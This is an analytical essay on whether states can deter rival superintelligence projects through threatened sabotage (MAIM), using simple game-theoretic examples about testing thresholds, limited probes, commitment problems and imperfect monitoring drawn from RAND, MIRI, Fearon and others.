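The early steps are meant to change the target's mind. Suppose the target initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the enforcer will eventually strike. That is below its testing threshold of 25 percent, so it goes ahead. The enforcer then launches an overt cyberattack. If that raises the target's estimate to 30 percent, the target should stop before the enforcer launches any missiles. The estimate will rise only if the target thinks a bluffer would have been less willing to launch the cyberattack. Delaney thinks such steps would be particularly useful for China, because it has issued many "final warnings" that little action followed, and Washington might mistake a real one for another bluff.

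The enforcer may not know whether a cyberattack would be enough to halt the project, and trying one could also show that it doesn't need to go further.

Covert sabotage is a poor way to show resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state that doesn't know who would carry it out. The expected damage may deter such a state, but if its engineers blame a ruined training run on faulty chips, their government learns nothing about the enforcer's resolve.

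After several cyberattacks and no missiles, the target might also wrongly conclude that the enforcer will never go beyond cyberattacks. In tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides carried on more slowly. Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is limited, and players do not face the losses that real leaders would. Still, the games give some reason to doubt that a target will always treat early sabotage as a warning of something worse.

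### When stopping costs as much as being struck

In RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that even a believable MAIM threat might fail. They write, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting AI development would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The state would lose its program in either case, so this objection would apply even if the target fully understood the enforcer's warnings.

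Suppose a target's ordinary AI work is worth 40 in total, and the enforcer demands that the target stop all of it. The target has 40 if it carries on and the enforcer does not attack, but nothing if it complies or if the enforcer destroys the program. L measures how much worse an attack is than complying, so L is zero. G is 40, so the testing threshold, G/(G + L), is 40/40, or one.

So the target should continue its AI program unless it is certain of an attack. Even at a 90 percent chance of attack, continuing is worth 4 on average, compared with zero for stopping. Under these conditions, an uncertain threat does not deter the target, however well the enforcer communicates it.

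The result weakens if the target would lose more than its program in an attack. Retaliation and a wider war might add a loss of 10, which would make L 10 and lower the threshold to 0.8. Further losses would lower it more. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds losses beyond the project. MIRI's essay argues that sabotaging the project alone probably wouldn't deter a highly motivated state, so the enforcer would have to threaten broader punishment, with a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

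A weak attack makes the problem worse. Suppose the target could rebuild after a strike and still end up with a program worth 15, while compliance would end the program for good. The target would then do better by being struck than by complying. It would be defying the threat rather than testing it, because it would go ahead even if a strike were certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping the program. A target that expects sabotage has to pay to protect itself, which leaves less for research. Suppose the program is worth 40 and the chance of an attack is 80 percent. Without defenses, continuing is worth 8 on average. If the target spends 10 on defenses that defeat half of all attacks, it keeps its program 60 percent of the time, for an average of 24, or 14 after paying for the defenses. The target should therefore build them and continue, but the threat has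 cut the program's average value from 40 to 14.

Hardening its facilities slows the target, but it also makes the program harder for the enforcer to stop later. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival that hardens its facilities while refusing talks and transparency would give other states "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. Hardening alone would prove much less, because cautious states have reasons to do it too. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that no one can gain from attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict. An enforcer that took such measures as proof of aggression could attack a state that was only trying to be safe.

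### A threat limited to automated AI research

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that the threat can steer a program away from its most dangerous methods. The enforcer would leave ordinary AI work alone but threaten to respond with severe sabotage if the target automated its AI research. A target that complied would keep most of its program and so still have something to lose.

Suppose ordinary AI work is worth 30 to the target and automated research would add 10. The table compares a threat against automated research alone with a demand to stop all AI work. The last row assumes automated research would add 90 instead of 10, because it might bring dominance.

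| What the enforcer forbids | What its attack destroys | G | L | Testing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI development | The whole program | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Automated research only | The whole program | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Automated research only | Only the automated research | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Automated research only (worth 90) | The whole program | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |

The RAND objection does not apply to the narrow threat when an attack would also destroy the ordinary work. That is a realistic result of a missile strike, since the same chips can serve both purposes. It is less likely with a careful cyberattack, which could halt the automated research and leave everything else running. The target would then be no worse off than if it had complied, so the threshold would return to one. The mildest steps on the escalation ladder therefore deter mainly because the target fears what might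 follow.

Compliance also has to be as valuable as the target believes. The target would keep its ordinary program only if the enforcer left it alone, and that program would lose much of its value if the enforcer automated its own research. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

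The narrow threat is also weak because automated research is harder to detect than a new data center. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticizes MAIM in general on this ground. If the enforcer would strike in 40 percent of the cases it noticed but would notice only half of them, the target faces a 20 percent risk, below its threshold of 25 percent.

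### The dispute over red lines

A threat against automated research also needs a recognizable line between what the enforcer permits and forbids. MIRI's essay gives seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern this line. A state should be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and the enforcer should be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The other four conditions are a believable capability and will to attack, a penalty greater than the target's gain, and a target that responds to incentives. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main flaw.

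AI systems help researchers a little more with each generation, so a target could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Critics call this salami slicing. Abecassis adds that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that. The developers may not know how capable it is, because later training and new tools can improve it in ways they didn't foresee.

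Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a useful red line: a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation with full autonomy. That case is clear, but a target trying to avoid an attack would probably stop short of it. It could let AI systems design and run every experiment and have a person approve each one. Because the red line specifies full autonomy, the target could argue that it had complied, even though the enforcer might see almost no difference in speed from full autonomy.

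Abecassis also worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. An enforcer with months could start with covert sabotage and see whether the target stopped, but one with only days might have to choose between a large strike and no response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if the line proves too close to superintelligence, better transparency would let states set earlier ones.

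Abecassis finds this argument circular, because MAIM's proponents expect the threat of attack to win inspections, but without inspections the enforcer may not know when the target has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with measures states can already take alone, such as espionage, and add verification later. If the enforcer's early measures also show that the target has crossed a line, as they suggest, the target may learn where the line is only by being attacked. This is better than learning it from a missile strike, but it gives the target a reason to keep pushing until the enforcer acts.

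MIRI's essay proposes moving the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which other states could monitor more easily. But an early line forbids much more of the target's program. This brings back the RAND objection that the more the target must give up to comply, the less it has left to lose in an attack.

A later proposal co-written by Abecassis, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt dangerous advances in AI among all its members but let them keep current, safe applications. A state would therefore give up less by joining than by obeying a rival's one-sided ban.

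## The case that doubt about resolve is not the main danger

The arguments for testing and for deterrence both rely on the premise that the target's doubt about the enforcer's resolve matters a great deal. Some analysts reject this premise. They think the threat is largely empty because no sensible enforcer would risk nuclear war over a rival's AI program. A different objection is that superintelligence could make a state so powerful that nobody could trust its promises. An enforcer that expected this might strike even if the target had never doubted its resolve.

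### Why AGI may leave nuclear deterrence in place

James Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the bargaining model, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other's cities. A nuclear-armed state can strike an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so even an attacker with far better forces can't safely invade. North Korea is much poorer and smaller than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely, and the huge American arsenal hasn't given Washington any noticeable power to make North Korea give them up. Fearon expects a state with AGI to face the same limits against a nuclear-armed rival, however fast its economy grows.

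A state could escape those limits only with a first strike that disarmed its rival or an almost perfect defense. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons before the rival could respond. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could also use decoys to make the strike harder.

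Missile defense has similar problems. A rival could get around it by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country, the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon's argument would fail if AGI allowed one side to control the minds of the other side's leaders. But he thinks analysts need to limit what they assume AGI could do. If they assume it could do anything physics allows, the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere.

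He concludes that an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack is not justified, because AGI is not likely enough to produce decisive weapons or overturn the balance of power. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

His argument is strongest against the fear of conquest. But he accepts that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces until their owners adapted, and that if only one side could disable the other's military communications, this could greatly help its conventional operations for a while. An enforcer could reasonably fear being at such a disadvantage even if it expected to recover.

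### Would a test then be safe?

Fearon's chapter compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. Nuclear crises are more like auctions, in which each state bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or some limited nuclear damage. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the prize.

Fearon does not apply the auction to a strike on an AI program, but the auction suggests that the target would often outbid the enforcer. The enforcer's leaders might accept a 1 percent risk of nuclear war to delay a program that did not threaten their country's survival. The target, with missiles landing on its territory, might accept a 3 percent risk to stop the attacks. An enforcer that foresaw being outbid would not strike.

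Wildeford and Delaney doubt the threat on more practical grounds. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and judge that mutual sabotage of AI lacks four of them and may lack the other three. A government under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them, and can expect its own retaliation to get through. An enforcer would be less sure what it could see and what its attack would achieve, so it has less reason to risk retaliation. They suggest China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr also finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI progress being reliable enough to justify starting a war.

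Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could refuse to be deterred by committing itself to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects, and making their progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without agreed red lines.

If these authors are right, a target could probably test the threat without being struck. This is an inference from their arguments, and none of them recommends a test. With the earlier values of G = 10 and L = 30, and a 2 percent chance of a strike, going ahead is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.2, which makes the decision look easy.

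But the example that set L at 30 did not count the possibility of nuclear war. That danger makes the enforcer reluctant to strike, and it also makes a strike much worse for the target. If L is 1,000, the testing threshold falls from 25 percent to about 1 percent. Going ahead with a 2 percent chance of a strike is then worth 9.8 − 20, or −10.2, so the target should hold back.

In the auction comparison, the target can also be unsure of the enforcer's resolve. If the target would accept a 3 percent risk and knows the enforcer would stop at 1 percent, it knows it will win. But if the enforcer might go as high as 5 percent, the target could start a contest and lose.

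A limited strike might not lead to a nuclear contest. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the RAND essay on the costs of stopping, writes that nuclear arsenals may do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure. But he is certain that some smaller or more ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, and he expects the boundary to be unclear in advance. An enforcer that thought its strike fell below that boundary might be much more willing to launch it than the target expected.

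### What the enforcer's leaders believe

Mueller's chapter also gives a more general answer to Fearon. He argues that whether AGI leads to war depends less on what it can do than on what leaders expect it to do. Even if AGI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a government convinced that its rival would soon be able to launch one might attack to prevent it.

He gives Japan in 1941 as an example of how desperation can lead a state into a disastrous war, and says Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI decisively might feel similarly. But he says they might also have no interest in attacking, either because they expect China to put the technology to better use even if the United States gets there first, or because they doubt that Washington could control AGI developed by a private laboratory. So Washington could face a desperate enforcer or a patient one, depending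 on beliefs it can't observe directly.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Fearon's countermeasures but warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. It also points out that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Fearon partly agrees about the danger, since he thinks a nuclear first strike is more likely to come from mutual fear in a crisis than from a plan made in advance.

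How much an enforcer would risk to stop a rival depends partly on what its leaders believe about AGI, and those beliefs are private information. The target can read the leaders' speeches, but an enforcer that wants its threat to work has reason to exaggerate its fear.

Suppose the target thinks an enforcer convinced of AGI's military power would strike with probability 0.7, and an unconvinced one with probability 0.05. If the target sees a 20 percent chance that the enforcer is convinced, the overall chance of a strike is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18 percent. That is below the original testing threshold of 25 percent, so the target tests the threat. If it saw a 40 percent chance that the enforcer was convinced, the overall chance of a strike would be 31 percent, and it would hold back.

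Leaders who accept Fearon's view of AGI may too readily assume that the enforcer does too. Leaders who race because they expect AGI to bring dominance have better reason to worry, because any evidence that convinced them may also have convinced the enforcer. The governments most eager to test a threat may therefore have the most reason to expect a strike.

Mueller advises a state leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. He notes that the US government has relatively little say in how AGI is portrayed, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to promote it to investors. An enforcer might therefore respond to claims that the target's own government doesn't believe.

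### How likely a preventive attack is

A RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines the risk through a framework of variables and three scenarios. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four main variables in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025):

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
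- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands.

The study finds that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Clark explains that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has more reason to think it can catch up. He also sees a dilemma for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but withholding this from them is hard to defend.

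Burdette and Demelash judge war to be unlikely in absolute terms, and they find that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but applies the comparison to preventive attacks, a term that can include limited uses of force.

These findings are judgments drawn from scenarios. A low overall probability of war also doesn't mean that testing a threat is safe. Suppose a target tests an enforcer's threat in five of 100 possible futures, and the enforcer attacks in two of those five and in none of the other 95. The overall chance of an attack is 2 percent, but the chance after a test is 40 percent. A target deciding whether to test needs to know the chance of an attack after a test.

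The RAND study's finding about monopolies also suggests that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state that already has AGI and wants to stop others from getting it. A target trying to catch up with such a state should therefore be especially careful about treating its threat as a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney imagine the opposite case, in which China is behind and threatens the American program.

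### Why war could come without any doubt

In all of this, the target is still uncertain about the enforcer's costs or beliefs. The commitment problem, Fearon's other main explanation for war, does not require such uncertainty.

The argument for MAIM, as Delaney restates it, is that states will use force because they fear for their survival. But a war would be enormously damaging, so the target should be willing to offer a lot to avoid one. It could promise never to use its system against the enforcer and to share the wealth the system created.

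But the enforcer may be unable to rely on such a promise. A state that breaks a treaty today can lose trade and military partners, which gives it some reason to keep its word. If superintelligence brought the dominance that MAIM's proponents expect, nobody could punish the target for breaking its promise. The enforcer might accept the target's superintelligence if it could be sure how the target would behave, but the target has no way to bind itself in advance.

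Fearon's 1995 article gives a condition under which such a shift in power leads to preventive war. As before, outcomes run from 0, the enforcer's preferred limit, to 1, no limit. The target would win a war today with probability p₁ and, if its program continues, a later war with a higher probability p₂. A war reduces the enforcer's payoff by e and settles the dispute for good. The enforcer weights the future by w and the present by 1 − w.

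If the enforcer fights now, it can expect

1 − p₁ − e

If it waits, the best it can hope for in the present is that the target concedes everything, which is worth 1. Later, the stronger target will demand as much as the enforcer would concede to avoid a war, leaving the enforcer with 1 − p₂ − e. Waiting is therefore worth at most

(1 − w) × 1 + w × (1 − p₂ − e)

Fighting now is better when

w × p₂ − p₁ > (1 − w) × e

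Fearon treats the loss from war as a one-time loss. Here it is spread over the whole future, but the condition is the same.

For example, let p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.8, e = 0.1 and w = 0.8. Fighting now is worth 0.6 to the enforcer. Waiting is worth at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, even if the target concedes everything for now. The enforcer therefore fights, although both sides know exactly how much damage war would do and how likely each is to win.

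A smaller shift would not cause a war. With the other values unchanged, the enforcer fights only if p₂ would rise above 0.4. It would also choose not to fight if its losses from war were large enough. If e is above 0.5, fighting now is worth less than 0.2, and the enforcer can get 0.2 by accepting the target's concessions now, even if the target takes everything later.

Fearon's 1995 condition shows how a large shift in power could make war rational, but his 2025 chapter gives reasons to think that AGI would not shift power that far between nuclear states, and that a war between them would be too destructive to choose. The RAND study, as Clark quotes it, describes when leaders "might roll the iron dice" and use force anyway. They would have to expect a decisive and irreversible shift that left them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and to think that force could prevent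 it without leading to a general war.

### Why a target that knows it will be struck should stop

In the example, the target can't credibly promise how it will act once it is powerful. But it may be able to avoid becoming that powerful by stopping the program.

In *Bargaining over Power* (2011), Thomas Chadefaux asked why a rising state wouldn't slow its own rise if a declining rival would otherwise attack before it was too late. States have agreed to demilitarized zones and given up weapons programs for similar reasons. In his model, where both sides know everything relevant about each other, a shift in power never leads to war if they can negotiate over what determines their power.

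A limit on the target's AI program is an agreement of this kind. Suppose the target may continue its program only until its chance of winning a later war reaches 0.35. The table gives each side's total result over the present and future. It assumes that war subtracts 0.1 from the target's result, as it does from the enforcer's, and that the target concedes everything in the present unless there is a war.

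| Outcome | Enforcer's result | Target's result |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Program continues until p₂ = 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Program stops at p₂ = 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The target would most like to finish its program in peace, but it can't if the enforcer is certain to strike first. It would get a payoff of 0.20 from a war and 0.36 from stopping at the limit, so it should stop. The enforcer also does slightly better if the target stops than if they fight.

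The enforcer only has to be able to see whether the program has stopped and to strike if it starts again. It doesn't have to trust the target's promises about the distant future. If the target resumed its program after reaching 0.35, a war would be worth 0.55 to the enforcer, compared with at most 0.28 from letting the program continue, so the target would know that the threat was still real.

If the enforcer can see an AI program and the target can stop it, the commitment problem alone therefore does not cause a war. It gives the enforcer a reason to strike, but it also gives a well-informed target a strong reason to negotiate.

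### What would keep the target from stopping

Chadefaux concluded that if a shift in power leads to war under these conditions, negotiating over power must have been impossible or too costly. For AI, negotiation might be impossible because the target could make progress that the enforcer can't see, so the enforcer couldn't tell whether the program had stopped.

Stopping might also destroy too much value. Chadefaux pointed to cases in which a state that gives up a source of power also loses its other uses. An AI program could bring large commercial and medical benefits besides military strength. The two sides together lose 0.2 in a war, so a limit can leave both of them better off only if it destroys less than 0.2. If it destroyed 0.3, the remaining 0.7 could not give the enforcer the 0.6 and the target the 0.2 that they could expect from fighting. A nuclear war would destroy far more than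 0.2, so a limit could destroy a lot of value and still be better than war for both.

The target also has more to lose by stopping if a third country would then overtake it. An agreement between two governments can't solve this unless the third country joins or both governments expect it to stay behind.

Domestic politics was another of Chadefaux's reasons. Wildeford and Delaney think that if an American government negotiated under a Chinese threat, opponents could portray it as weak and giving in to blackmail, even if negotiating was the right decision. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that leaders may refuse to trade away national autonomy, out of conviction or fear of looking unpatriotic. A leader who expected to lose office for stopping the AI program might choose war, even if war was worse for the country.

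Doubt about resolve could have the same effect. The target in the table stopped because it was certain of a strike. If it thinks a strike is only 50 percent likely, continuing is worth 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.46 on average, more than the 0.36 it would get by stopping. Because finishing the program is worth so much to the target, it should continue unless it thinks a strike is more than about 69 percent likely.

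## How a series of small tests could end in war

In the examples so far, the target made one large decision, to go ahead or to hold back. A real government could instead go slightly over the limit and watch what the enforcer does before deciding whether to go further. If the enforcer does nothing, a strike looks less likely. If the enforcer responds, the target can stop before it has lost much. This seemingly cautious approach is safe only if the target reads the enforcer's inaction correctly and can still stop when a response comes.

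### Limited probes and faits accomplis

Alexander George and Richard Smoke described two ways of challenging a threat in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974). In a limited probe, a challenger unsure of the defender's commitment takes a small step that it can control and reverse, to see how the defender responds. In a fait accompli, the challenger tries to get everything it wants before the defender can react, usually because it thinks the defender has no firm commitment to act.

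Dan Altman, who studies territorial conflict, defines a fait accompli a little differently, as a limited gain that a state simply takes, hoping its opponent will let it go rather than escalate. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he found that since 1918 states had gained territory this way far more often than by threatening an opponent into giving it up. His later article, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), found that challengers increasingly seized small regions and then tried to avoid war, often choosing places with few people and no garrison. Some of these seizures still led to war.

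In a limited probe, the target might start a training run ten percent over the limit at a site the enforcer already watches, and be ready to halt it if the enforcer objects. In a fait accompli, it might finish a much larger run in secret and then announce the model. A strike on the data center could still destroy chips the target needs to run and improve the model, but it would not remove copies stored elsewhere.

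Because AI progress is hard to reverse, the enforcer may see a fait accompli where the target intended a probe. A patrol that crosses a border can withdraw, and both sides can see that it has. A target that deletes a model can't prove that it kept no copy, and its researchers will remember what they learned. If the target keeps what it gains from each step, a series of probes can also turn into salami slicing.

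### What the target learns from two unanswered steps

The target in the earlier example, with a testing threshold of 0.25, stood to gain 10 from an unopposed push and lose 30 from a strike. It now believes there is a 0.40 chance that the enforcer is resolute, meaning the enforcer would strike in response to a full push. That is above the target's threshold, so it should not make the full push. But it can take small steps first. A resolute enforcer answers each step with probability 0.3, and a bluffer never answers.

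If the first step goes unanswered, the chance that the enforcer is resolute falls to

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.88 = 0.318

After a second unanswered step, the chance that the enforcer will strike in response to a full push is 0.196/0.796, or 0.246. That is just below the threshold, so the target makes its full push and runs about a one-in-four risk of a strike.

The target has reasoned correctly, but the option of taking small steps has made a strike on its full program possible. Without that option, it would have stayed within the limit and there would have been no strike. At the start, there is a 60 percent chance that the enforcer is bluffing and the push succeeds. There is a 20 percent chance that a resolute enforcer answers one of the first two steps and the target stops. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, a resolute enforcer lets both steps pass and then strikes.

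The target takes this risk for an average gain of only 0.12 (0.6 × 10 − 0.196 × 30). If a response to a small step, such as a damaging cyberattack, harms the target by more than about 0.6, the plan is worse than never starting. But once both steps have gone unanswered, the target still does slightly better by pushing than by holding back.

The threshold shows when a full push is better than holding back, but the target may do better than either by taking a third small step first. If the enforcer lets that step pass too, the chance that it is resolute falls to 0.186. Planning for three steps instead of two raises the target's average result from 0.12 to 1.88, before counting any losses from the enforcer's responses. A target in no hurry should therefore keep taking small steps for a while, though leaders who fear that a third country is catching up may not want to wait.

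This advantage depends on small steps drawing small responses. If the enforcer would answer even a small step with a full strike, and the target would lose 30 either way, the plan is worth −6 to the target, the same as making its full push at once.

The example assumes that the enforcer sees every step, that its chance of responding stays at 0.3, and that the target knows this number. It also assumes that the small steps bring no gain of their own and that a bluffer never responds. Each assumption is doubtful for AI. The example also has a resolute enforcer let some steps pass, which is odd because its inaction encourages the push it wants to prevent.

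### Why a resolute enforcer might wait

An enforcer willing to fight over superintelligence may not be willing to fight over a run ten percent above the limit. It may not know whether the target's government ordered the run or a company exceeded the limit by accident. Its allies may want more evidence before supporting any response. The enforcer can also lose an advantage by responding, because a cyberattack on one run would show the target which of its systems the enforcer had entered.

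The enforcer could still answer early. The table varies how often a resolute enforcer answers and keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Chance that a resolute enforcer answers each step | Unanswered steps before the full push | Chance that a resolute enforcer faces the full push |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 48% |
| 30% | 2 | 49% |
| 60% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

Answering 30 percent of steps instead of 10 percent doesn't help the enforcer. It is more likely to show its resolve at each step, but the target needs fewer unanswered steps to become confident that the threat is a bluff. The enforcer gains a lot only by answering almost every time. If it answered every step, the target would learn after one step whether the threat was real.

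So a resolute enforcer has good reason to answer the first step it can clearly identify, as long as it can do so without starting a war. A protest would be safe but weak evidence of resolve, because a bluffer can protest too. An open cyberattack, which is low on the escalation ladder, could be better evidence. If the enforcer answered every step, it would also punish accidents, and it would have to keep responding to later steps to avoid seeming to have lost its nerve.

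### When inaction means something else

The enforcer may not have responded because it didn't detect anything. In the AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold writes that chips, computing power and data centers are relatively easy to watch, while new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data are much harder. He thinks these less visible advances could matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because it needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models. At least a dozen American laboratories were also working on frontier models when he wrote, some across several sites, so a foreign intelligence service would have many places to watch.

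If a resolute enforcer notices only half of the small steps, it answers each step with probability 0.15 instead of 0.3, so the target learns much more slowly.

| Unanswered steps | Chance of a resolute enforcer if it sees every step | Chance of a resolute enforcer if it sees half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

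The target should now wait for five unanswered steps before a full push. If it wrongly assumes the enforcer saw everything, it will push after two, when the real chance of a strike is about 33 percent. The push is then worth about −3 on average, although its leaders believe the value is slightly above zero.

A target can reduce this problem by making its steps obvious, for example by announcing them. But Arnold expects states to hide their progress and even to spread false information that understates it, since a rival that thinks it is far ahead has less reason to attack. After years of such deception, the enforcer may not know whether an announced step is real, or whether it is the most advanced work under way.

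An enforcer preparing to strike may also stay silent to avoid alerting the target, while a bluffer may protest loudly because it plans to do nothing more. If a bluffer protests half the time and a resolute enforcer only 30 percent of the time, silence should raise the target's estimate that the enforcer is resolute from 0.40 to about 0.48. Leaders who took the silence as good news would wrongly lower that estimate.

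The target may misread even a response that it sees. Michael Swaine, a specialist on China, helped organize a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) reports that the American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This was one simulation, and players may read each other differently when the stakes are real. Still, an enforcer that held its forces at a distance to give the target time could similarly seem to be preparing to attack.

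### Different lines and sudden jumps

In the example, both sides know which step is small and which is the full push. With AI, they may disagree about which steps are small. The target may consider a training run small because it uses only ten percent more computing power, while the enforcer may care about what the new model can do. Neither view is unreasonable, and the two sides may discover that they disagree only when the enforcer strikes.

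The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers this kind of uncertainty the main danger. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure about each other's capabilities, intentions and thresholds for action. Companies lead most of the advanced work and follow their own timetables. A crisis could therefore begin if a company made a competitive decision that no government intended as a challenge, and an enforcer responded because it believed a government was testing it.

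Kreps concludes from this that moving to AGI faster might be safer, because it would shorten the uncertain period. She also hopes AGI could help governments simulate how a rival would interpret a move. Her argument depends on enough openness for governments and leading companies to follow each other's progress through published evaluations, computing use and disclosures about models. She admits that a state that opened up when its rival did not could be at a disadvantage.

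Openness matters more to Kreps's argument than speed. If a program is visible, the enforcer can recognize a small step as small, whether the program is fast or slow. A fast, hidden program gives both sides less time to correct a mistake. In another chapter of the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that racing is itself the problem, because companies and states that compete without restraint cut corners on safety and security. RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast on the resilience strategy by Frelinger and Mueller, also raises Kreps's concern about misunderstanding during the transition. Frelinger says countries may act unpredictably because so much depends on expectations about the future. But he and Mueller want the United States to prepare for a risky transition instead of concentrating on getting through it first.

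A step can also turn out larger than the target planned, because developers can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do. If each step had an independent 5 percent chance of producing a jump in capability that a resolute enforcer would not tolerate, ten steps would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. With such a jump, the target would cross the enforcer's line without ever having decided on a full push. Taking smaller steps helps only if the size of a step predicts the resulting capability reasonably well.

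Arnold warns that if a breakthrough seemed close, each side might expect the other to attack and consider striking first. The target would then have little reason to expect the enforcer to keep ignoring small steps, because the enforcer ignored the earlier ones when it believed it had time.

### Why imperfect observation can cause war on its own

None of these problems would arise if each side could see everything the other did. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) models what can happen when one side's actions may be hidden. A state decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and its rival decides whether to fight a preventive war. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters any shift large enough to justify a war, and peace holds, as in Chadefaux's model. If the investment might go unseen, the state may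 make it secretly, hoping to complete the shift before the rival can respond. The rival knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone, and sometimes the state it attacks has invested nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

A much simpler game than theirs, with made-up numbers, shows how both errors can come from good reasoning. Running a secret AI program lowers the target's payoff by 3 and raises it by 10 if the enforcer does not strike. A strike lowers the target's payoff by 30, whether or not it has a secret program. The enforcer loses 20 if the program succeeds and 8 if it strikes. Both sides know all the numbers, so there is no doubt about resolve. The enforcer finds proof of a secret program 10 percent of the time, and it never finds false proof.

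The enforcer strikes if it has proof, because 8 is less than 20. Without proof, the choice is harder. If the enforcer always waited for proof, a secret program would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 3, or +3, so the target would cheat. But if the target always cheated, the enforcer should strike without waiting. And if the enforcer always struck, a secret program would only waste the target's money.

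In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. The target cheats about 43 percent of the time, and the enforcer strikes half the time when it finds nothing. Overall, there is a 23 percent chance that the target has a secret program and the enforcer strikes it, and a 29 percent chance that the target has complied and the enforcer strikes it anyway.

Better monitoring can end the problem even if it is far from perfect. If the enforcer finds at least 17.5 percent of secret programs, cheating is no longer worthwhile for the target, so it complies and the enforcer can wait for proof. The required detection rate rises with the value of a secret program to the target. If that value is 90 instead of 10, because the target expects superintelligence to bring dominance, the enforcer must find at least 72.5 percent.

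False alarms make deterrence harder. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, but Arnold doubts that either government would do so accurately and in time. Deterrence that works can also undermine itself, because if the target nearly always complies, most alarms will be false and a sensible enforcer will start to ignore them. The target then has a reason to cheat again.

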